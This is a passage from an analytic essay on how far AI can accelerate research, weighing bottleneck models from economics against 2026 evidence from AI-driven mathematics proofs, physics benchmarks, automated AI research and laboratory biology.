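Jones's main evidence for a value near −1 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, from how the results of research varied with the people who did it. θ appeared to be below zero in every field, and was about −1 in the median field. Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that uses the harmonic mean to calculate a system's speed from the speeds of its parts.

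The 2019 study is limited because it compared people, not machines. It can show that a strong colleague only partly makes up for a weak one, but not how far a very cheap simulation can make up for a shortage of laboratory experiments. Jones notes the difference but argues that the same principles apply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI that improves AI, relies on a similar assumption when it uses historical data on human researchers to predict what AI researchers would add.

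Jones also argues that computers have already made some research tasks enormously faster. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economics has not sped up nearly as much, which he takes as a strong sign that θ is low. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because inverting matrices may never have been a large part of economics. If it was 1% of the work, making it 5 million times as fast would speed up the whole field by only 17%, even if θ were zero and there were no ceiling on the overall speedup.

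*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing power and researchers' labour, though only for AI research. It used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. A σ near zero means neither can make up for a lack of the other, and corresponds to an extremely negative θ. The study found a σ of about zero when it allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. On that estimate, more research labour without more computing power achieves very little. But the result depended heavily on how the study modelled research, and the data on computing and wages were limited.

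Economists who agree that bottlenecks exist can also disagree about whether they impose a ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues divide science into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they warn that poor productivity at any stage can hold back the rest. But their model multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold or thousandfold gain at one stage raises the productivity of science as a whole by the same factor. This could not happen with θ at −1. Such overall gains would be hard to believe in testing-heavy fields, where better ideas still have to wait for laboratory tests.

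A θ of −1 is a reasonable starting point, but there is too little evidence to rule out −0.5 or −2, and the value probably differs between fields.

### Can intelligence find ways round the limits?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that intelligence has diminishing returns. He lists five things that limit what it can do:

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
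- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Some of these protect people and others merely cause delay.
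- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computation needs.

He replies that many of these limits are firm only in the short run. An AI might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, design a larger accelerator to collect the missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. Over time, AI would find ways round the other limits, though some would never disappear completely.

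In Jones's model, getting around a bottleneck usually means automating a larger share of research tasks, as when a simulation replaces an experiment that a person used to run. Amodei's reply is therefore compatible with the model, but his forecast then depends on how many tasks can be automated and how soon. Jones calculates that, for θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however intelligent the AI is. To reach that speed-up, machines must also become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

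Amodei expects AI to reach this threshold in biology. He describes a "virtual biologist" that performs, directs and improves nearly everything biologists do, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. In the model, the automation share rises if a robot does the bench work, but not if the AI tells a graduate student what to do, because the student still does the task and it takes just as long.

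Finding a way round a task AI cannot do is also research, with bottlenecks of its own. To show that a test on cultured cells can replace an animal experiment, someone has to run both and compare the results. Removing one bottleneck also often exposes another. Amodei notes that the cost of sequencing genomes has fallen by several orders of magnitude in the last couple of decades. Biology overall hasn't sped up nearly as much, because researchers still have to find out what the genes do.

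Some readers think Amodei overstates the limits. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or avoided, because AI would apply many times more thinking to them than civilisation has yet spent on any topic. Another argues that humanlike robots alone could make experiments at least ten times as fast. This is a fair objection to assuming that the tasks AI cannot do today will always need humans. But being unable to rule out a way around the bottlenecks does not show that one exists, or that AI would find it within Amodei's five to ten years.

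How fast the automation share rises may therefore matter more than its current level. Tadepalli estimates this speed for AI research from the growing length of tasks that models can complete. Human-only tasks limit how much research can get done, and in his central estimate this limit doubles 3.45 times each time the total research done so far doubles. If it doubles more than once, bottlenecks in human thinking will not stop progress from accelerating. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so these bottlenecks could still prevent acceleration. The estimate also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that fast enough automation could overcome the hard tasks, but says there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow research. There is even less evidence for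 laboratory sciences than for AI research.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Even if research speeds up, the economy that uses its results has bottlenecks too. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". For example, a tenfold improvement in solar cells does not make electricity ten times cheaper if installation and cables still cost the same.

Charles Jones, another economist, and Christopher Tonetti study the economy-wide problem in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. That corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones assumes for research.

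Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all of its tasks with infinite productivity, total output would rise by about 2% for σ = 0.5, and by less for σ = 0.3. If AI did the same for all cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% for σ = 0.3 and by 50% for σ = 0.5 (equivalent to θ = −1). For the same share and θ, Benjamin Jones's formula gives 2.25 times the original output, because it includes the extra work on the remaining tasks that the freed money pays for, while Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds everything else fixed.

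These are one-time gains, but in the paper's simulations of growth, automation also produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

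History offers some support for the idea that weak links, the tasks machines cannot do, hold back output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines helped mainly because they spread to more tasks. Computers' share of income has also fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, even as computing power has grown enormously. This is what we would expect if computers cannot easily replace other inputs.

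But the paper is marked as preliminary, and one of its main inputs is shaky. Its estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people depends on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks had become automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half as high as those judgments imply, the estimate drops to 0.1 percentage points.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that models of this kind miss much of what is new about AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI. It treats each task as work for either a person or a machine, but a better tool may help a person get more done at a bottleneck task. If AI becomes a kind of digital worker,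 investment can increase the supply of workers, which would remove the main drag on growth in the model.

The point about digital workers is the strongest of these, but it doesn't refute the idea of weak links. It is a prediction that AI will be able to do the tasks that Jones and Tonetti leave to people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with them on similar grounds. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than they assume. The fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper reaches 13%. Coey's point about incentives is harder to answer, because it would apply even if AI could not yet do the bottleneck tasks. Companies would spend heavily on making those tasks easier, and a model based on average past progress would underestimate the result.

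In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) still expects the large gains to come late, because growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. For curing a particular disease, though, the bottlenecks in that field matter more than the average for the economy.

### Estimating the ceiling for one field

Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, to estimate the ceiling for a particular field. The procedure has four steps:

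1. Define the result the field is trying to achieve, and list the tasks it requires and what the field spends on each. For the tasks people do, working hours are a reasonable guide to spending.
2. Mark the tasks that AI does well and cheaply. For each one, divide the number of correct results AI produces per dollar by the number a person produces. AI has the advantage if the answer is above 1, once its costs include the time people spend checking its work.
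3. Estimate θ. The best way is an experiment that gives some teams more of one input, such as data analysis, and measures how much sooner they finish. Without one, it is safer to try several values between −0.5 and −2.
4. Add up the share of spending that goes to tasks AI cannot do. Raise that share to the power −1/b to get the ceiling. For θ = −1, this means dividing 1 by the square of the share.

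Jones's example for the second step is PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, with the work split into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best model could do 21% of them. If people would otherwise have done all the work, that leaves them 79% of it, and the ceiling for θ = −1 is 1/0.79², or 1.6. Models have improved a great deal since then, so using the method today would require new results.

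Suppose a laboratory science spends $100 million a year, with $60 million going to researchers, $10 million to computing, and $30 million to equipment, materials and buildings. Researchers spend half their time at a desk and half at the bench. If AI can do all the desk work and computing, it covers $40 million of the spending. The remaining share is 0.6, so the ceiling is about 2.8 for θ = −1, 4.6 for θ = −0.5 and 2.2 for θ = −2.

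If robots then take over half of the bench work, the remaining share falls to 0.45, and the ceiling for θ = −1 rises to 4.9. The laboratory would gain more from robots that can handle cells than from an AI even better at desk work, because the original ceiling already assumes perfect desk work. In pure mathematics, AI might be able to do work that accounts for 95% of the spending, and the ceiling for the same θ would be 400.

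## What happened where AI already does research

AI could speed up pure mathematics much more than a laboratory science, largely because answers in mathematics are much faster to check. A computer can check a proof in hours, while a biologist may need months of experiments to test one hypothesis. If the bottleneck argument is correct, AI should have achieved most in fields where answers are fastest to check. The results of 2026 allow a first test of this.

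### Why the cost of checking matters

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) also contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In those two fields, checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, so AI can produce huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that work. This has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

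A simple formula shows how much this matters:

cost per success = (cost of producing a candidate + cost of checking it) / chance that a candidate is right

Suppose a candidate costs $10 to produce and one in 1,000 is right. If checking is free, a success costs $10,000. If each check costs $5,000, a success costs $5.01 million, and an AI that produced candidates for free would save only $10,000. An AI whose candidates were right ten times as often would cut the cost to $501,000. So when checking is expensive, improving the candidates is worth far more than producing more of them.

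Unreliable tests make matters worse. If a test passes every correct candidate but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 51 of the 1,000 candidates pass, and only one of them is right. Ten times as many candidates would produce ten times as many false leads. When each guess depends on the result of the last test, twenty rounds of three-month experiments take five years, however fast the AI works between them.

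### Mathematics

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language in which every step is explicit. People then only need to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one they meant.

The best-known result of the year concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast weather and study blood flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

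On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, moving ever faster while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's staff set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
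2. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
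4. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At 2.5 million tokens per workday, the figure used earlier for software tasks, that is 52,000 workdays, or more than 200 years of one person's work. Given the uncertainty about tokens, it could be anywhere from 70 to 700 years. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

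This is good evidence that many copies of one model can be useful together, at least with some management. Copies tend to share blind spots, and OpenAI's staff countered this by giving the groups different tasks and encouraging different approaches. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe a smaller run on the same problem, so it isn't clear whether 10,000 agents achieved much more than 1,000 would have.

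According to the account, people still chose the problems, noticed which one had become promising, moved the agents and decided when to pool ideas. These decisions took little time compared with 200 years of work, but the proof might not have appeared without them.

### Who deserves the credit

Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method behind the proof in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and extended it with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. It produces infinite speeds without relying on computer simulation, by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions on top of one another. Tao (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, explains that each new layer is a small, fast ripple, which the slower motion beneath it amplifies until the ripple dominates. By 2023 the pair had used the method to make a version of the Euler equations break down, but only with an outside force too irregular for the Millennium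 problem. AI then worked out how to use a smooth force instead.

Two teams took that step at almost the same time. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had done it for the Euler equations and some related ones. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Lean played a major role in both projects (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

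Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denies this and says that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem independently by completely different means. According to the magazine, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It accepts that the pair's result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first.

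The dispute affects how much we can learn from the episode about AI as a researcher. If the agents found the Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa approach in published papers and saw how to complete it, they did what a very strong mathematician might do. If a hint about the pair's unpublished progress reached the model, the agents did less. In either case, they didn't invent the overall strategy. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also raises the practical question of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Scientists who decide they can't will get less research help from AI, however good the models are.

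### Proofs that people have not yet absorbed

More results followed in November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three of them in order of how well people have digested them:

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force at all. They wrote a version that people can read as well as one in Lean.
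- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. This proof also has a Lean version. The written version is readable in principle, but Tao says that it needs more work to become a proper, professional proof.
- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, so mathematicians are still trying to extract its strategy.

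The second result is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because nothing outside the fluid drives it to infinite speed.

In these proofs, the bottleneck moved from finding and checking a proof to explaining it. Finding and checking used to take years, and the write-up was a small part of the work. Now AI can find a proof and Lean can check it before anyone understands it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and after the two had a checked proof, they spent weeks trying to make it readable. Unless AI takes over the explaining too, people will still need to do this work if they want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, though not if they only need to know whether the theorem is true.

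### Theoretical physics

In theoretical physics, two studies from late 2026 tested some of the same AI models on calculations, which are often easy to check, and on research projects, which are not.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for 50 problems related to current research whose answers had never been published. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had recently solved, such as by moving it from five dimensions to four, so that the old answer would not help in guessing the new one. Each answer is easy to verify and is usually a number. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one problem, and physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The AI models received no hints.

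GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and 46 when it couldn't. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. The graders first marked several of Astra's 49 correct answers wrong, then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. The one problem Astra missed with search, which no model solved, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it.

Running the whole set with Astra cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. If a day of an expert's time costs $300, AI did each problem for less than a hundredth of that price. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences between scores mean little. Some contributors had used AI tools when solving their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that answers leaked to the AI companies.

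AI working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues explain that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned that question into something one can calculate. In their experience, AI agents have poor taste in problems and focus on details that people find uninteresting. The agents are also bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions.

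*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on something closer to a whole project. Forty-two physicists turned their own research projects, which had taken about 270 days on average, into 56 tasks. The AI received the sort of brief a professor might give at the start of a project and had ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. It passed only if its numerical results were correct and its paper met every requirement the physicists considered essential.

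The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. GPT-6 Astra, nearly perfect at calculations, passed 23% at the same setting. Unfair marking isn't the main reason for the low scores. An AI reviewer using the same criteria gave the physicists' own papers 96% on average, and a manual check of 168 Astra attempts found only nine that had been wrongly failed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that several leading physics tests were faulty, so such checks are worthwhile.

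In 48% of failed attempts the reasoning wasn't rigorous enough, in 34% the AI lacked an expert's intuition for what matters, and in 27% it handled the literature badly (an attempt could have several faults). Few attempts failed because the AI didn't know enough physics. One typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check could never fail.

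That mistake shows why easy checking matters. Opus passed 27% of single attempts, but it passed at least one of its three attempts on 45% of the tasks. If a physicist could tell without effort which attempt was right, running the model three times would be a simple way to improve the results. Lean does this checking in mathematics. In a real physics project nobody has the answer in advance, so a person has to read all three papers and find the flaws.

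Still, passing a quarter of these tasks within ten hours is remarkable, and the scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed only 7%. But the contrast with the 98% is what one would expect from Benjamin Jones's model. If concrete calculations make up a quarter of a theorist's work, making them free and perfect speeds up research by a factor of at most 1.8 when θ is −1.

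### AI research and the limits of peer review

Research on AI seems well suited to automation, because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major AI conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

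The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the three most promising papers from a larger number. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. Common faults included naive ideas, code that didn't carry out the idea, and inaccurate citations. The system used models that are now old, so it would probably do better with current ones.

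Acceptance is a poor test of a paper because peer review is unreliable. Yamada and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other rejected. If every committee decided independently at that rate, a paper that deserved rejection would have about a 61% chance of being accepted within five tries. An AI system that writes papers and resubmits them until they pass could therefore fill journals without discovering much. Rerunning the experiments would be a better check, and AI could do that too, but it takes computing time and doesn't show whether the question was worth asking.

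### Laboratory biology

AI systems have also proposed hypotheses that biologists then tested in the laboratory. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two such systems, both described in papers that Nature published in 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and analyses data. Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, found a possible drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people. Both systems took hours to do the reading, refining and interpreting that normally take a team weeks or months.

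Blekhman argues that AI's speed at reading and forming hypotheses matters less than it seems, because most of a biomedical project's time goes to other steps. In Blekhman's example, reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, so AI can save no more than that by speeding them up. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some have to grow old before they show a disease. Ethics approvals, recruitment of volunteers and peer review add further delays.

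That is right about how long one project takes, but it applies less to how many projects a laboratory can finish. Researchers can work on something else while the mice grow. If AI saves them time on every project, they may be able to run more at once, as long as they have the money, animals and equipment. The 5% is only an example, and the saving could be much greater in a field such as genomics, where data analysis is a large part of the work.

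AI could also help by choosing better experiments, which would raise the chance of success in the formula above, but the evidence on this is thin. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin's developers judged its ranking of candidates by whether it was consistent and agreed with experts' preferences, neither of which shows that highly ranked drugs work more often. The reader sensibly proposes including two or three low-ranked candidates in each laboratory screen and comparing their success rate with that of the highly ranked ones. The reader also notes that the laboratory changed the experiment Robin had proposed, using artificial beads and a standard cell line because they were quicker to get than the suggested materials.

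The time needed for checking isn't fixed, however. Capable, a startup in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Most of the others make the compounds, control their quality and test them in cells and mice. The company keeps veterinarians on standby and gets its procedures approved in advance. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. But a company is more likely to pay for such a laboratory if it has a steady supply of drugs worth testing, and AI can provide that.

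### How well the pattern fits

Broadly, AI has done better in fields where its results are easier to check. It has solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In physics, it is excellent at calculations but usually fails at whole projects. Zitnik reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems in biology, but that examples of AI going from a hypothesis to an experiment to a better hypothesis are still often anecdotal.

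Two things complicate this explanation. First, AI companies have spent a great deal on mathematics, partly because it makes a good demonstration, and similar spending on another field might have brought more progress there. Easy checking probably attracted some of that spending, so their effects are hard to separate. Second, a calculation in theoretical physics is nearly as easy to check as one in mathematics, yet physics hasn't had the same breakthroughs. According to Chandra and colleagues, the missing part is finding the right question. Mathematicians had already found it for Navier–Stokes, and the Clay Institute had published an exact statement of what would count as a solution.

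### Answers without understanding

Some leading mathematicians deny that solving more problems always means more progress. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then simplify, teach and eventually put in textbooks. AI companies now treat the problems as a benchmark, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also worry about credit for earlier work and the training of students.

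Paper counts have the same weakness as a measure of progress. Early evidence gives the medallists some support. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from it. Even a failed attempt can teach something. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but in trying he discovered a general rule about the differences between successive powers.

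The medallists' warning is about φ, the difficulty parameter in the growth formula. Past discoveries make new ones easier only if somebody can build on them. If proofs that nobody understands accumulate, φ could fall even as the number of solved problems rises.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but calls it "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb, and that a checked machine proof is one more tool to build on. He compares it with GPS, which lets anyone find their position without the skills navigators once needed. In the other response, researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees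 that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that.

Nguyen's reply is more convincing for applied problems than for mathematics, where the medallists' goal is understanding itself. For many purposes, a working answer is enough if someone has tested it properly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Understanding is still useful in medicine, because it helps researchers predict when a treatment will fail and design the next one.

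### What carries over to climate change, disease and poverty

The Navier–Stokes proof has no immediate practical use, as Quanta Magazine explains. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so the proof won't change how engineers design aircraft. The year's most impressive piece of AI research therefore tests only the first half of the argument, that more research capacity leads to more discoveries. It can't show whether discoveries reach the people who need them, because a theorem doesn't have to be manufactured, approved or sold.

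OpenAI could also choose which problem to work on. It tried every open Millennium problem, then moved its agents to the one that looked most promising. The result is therefore a poor guide to how AI would do on a problem chosen for its importance. A health ministry trying to control malaria, for example, can't switch to an easier disease when early work goes badly.

The time and effort needed to check a result also vary within each of the three problems. A computer can simulate a new battery material in hours, but only years of use will show how long a battery made from it lasts. A laboratory can test a drug on cells in days, but a trial has to follow patients for as long as the disease takes to develop. Researchers usually have to try a policy on thousands of people and wait to find out whether it reduces poverty, and the result may differ in another country.

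## How people and AI can divide research between them

Where results take months or years to check, people will probably do part of the work for some time, and the pace of research will depend on how they and AI divide it. AI differs a lot from human researchers, and a good division of labour would use those differences rather than treat AI as extra staff to be given whatever needs doing.

### Why a different mind can add more

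Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the mistakes in a paper. A second reviewer with the same blind spots would miss the same 20%. A worse reviewer, who misses half of all mistakes but at random, would be more useful, because the pair would miss only 10%.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 73 researchers and 25 AI models predicted which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. On one of the race tasks, individual people and models were about equally accurate, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Pooling each group's predictions raised the people's score to 0.58 but the models' only to 0.48, because the people had more varied ideas and their errors cancelled out better. People didn't have this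 advantage on every task, and on a harder one involving combinations of features, individual models did much better than individual people.

People and AI complement each other if each can do well what the other does poorly. This is more valuable when research has bottlenecks, because help with the slowest tasks adds more than extra expertise in the fast ones.

### What each does well

AI's advantages in reading, memory and search are easy to demonstrate. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, started with about 249 million statements from biomedical publications, more than anyone could read or remember. Each statement linked two things, such as a drug and a disease. Their system listed 1.5 million unreported links related to ageing that passed its confidence threshold. AI can also search for days without tiring, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did.

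Models are weaker at perception. An exam by Kelly and colleagues showed how unreliable they can be on easy questions. It puts the questions in 136 groups of four close variants. A model counts as reliable on a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers, so small error rates add up quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single answers but 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

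People answered 91% of the exam's original questions correctly, compared with 96% to 98% for the best models, though nobody gave people the 16-answer test. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for AI. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which exaggerates AI's weaknesses but doesn't explain why the pattern is so nearly opposite to the human one.

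*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, found consistent weaknesses in AI models. Misreading pictures caused 73% of their wrong answers, and more thinking time hardly reduced these errors. This matters for any science that relies on microscope slides, scans or field photographs. However, the models are improving fast. GPT-6 Astra was reliable on 74% of the groups of picture questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 90%. A laboratory that assigns all its visual work to people today might have to reconsider within a year.

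Many psychology experiments are online questionnaires, so running them takes no hands-on skill. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), an AI system did the whole job. It designed experiments, ran them on people recruited over the internet, analysed the answers and revised its theories. In all three areas tested, it found theories that predicted people's behaviour better than the leading published ones. But its theory of which coin-toss sequences look random is harder for people to learn from, because it has 17 general parameters and six more for each participant, whereas the most complex published theory has seven in total.

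The best evidence on choosing questions and judging their importance comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 26 models proposed hypotheses based on puzzles from recent papers, and 6,749 of the papers' authors rated them. The models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and for 91% of those papers, none of the models did. Findings of no effect are useful because they help other researchers know where to stop looking.

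AI models also rated the hypotheses more leniently than the scientists did, placing nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low ratings. The models used, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. AI can also partly learn this kind of judgement, since a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with them better than human reviewers agree with each other. The scientists were biased too, preferring ideas that resembled their own work. The most cited among them were also less willing to pursue AI's hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them.

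Accountability is the one human responsibility that better models won't change by themselves. If a trial harms a patient, the patient needs a person or institution to hold responsible, because an AI model can't be sued or lose a licence. Somebody also has to decide whether an experiment is worth its cost. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that human experts do this when AI is only a tool. An autonomous system would have to weigh the costs itself, or it would propose sound experiments that nobody can afford.

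### The burden of knowledge

AI's breadth of reading could help with the growing amount that each generation of researchers must learn from scratch before it can add anything to its field. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, called this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising, which makes them depend on teams. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, for example, had the idea for the microprocessor but needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

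Jones found both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at which people first patented something rose by about eight months per decade.
- Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

The age trend is less certain than the others because it comes from a subset of inventors that wasn't a random sample. Drug patents had twice as many inventors as patents for amusement devices, but people made their first invention at about 29 in nearly every field. Where there is more to know, inventors apparently each learn a smaller part of it and work in bigger teams, rather than studying for longer.

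AI could supply specialist knowledge that a researcher lacks. A biologist who needs unfamiliar statistics could ask a model instead of finding a collaborator or spending a year on courses. The biologist could also move to a new field more easily.

How much this would speed up science depends on why research has been getting harder. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as a shortage of easy ideas does, and both would show up as a low difficulty parameter (φ). AI could undo some of the decline in research productivity if the burden is a large part of the cause, but its wider reading will help much less if the easy ideas have run out. In either case, AI will relieve only part of the burden, because a biologist will still have to know enough statistics to notice when the AI gets them wrong.

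### Finding ideas that scientists would miss

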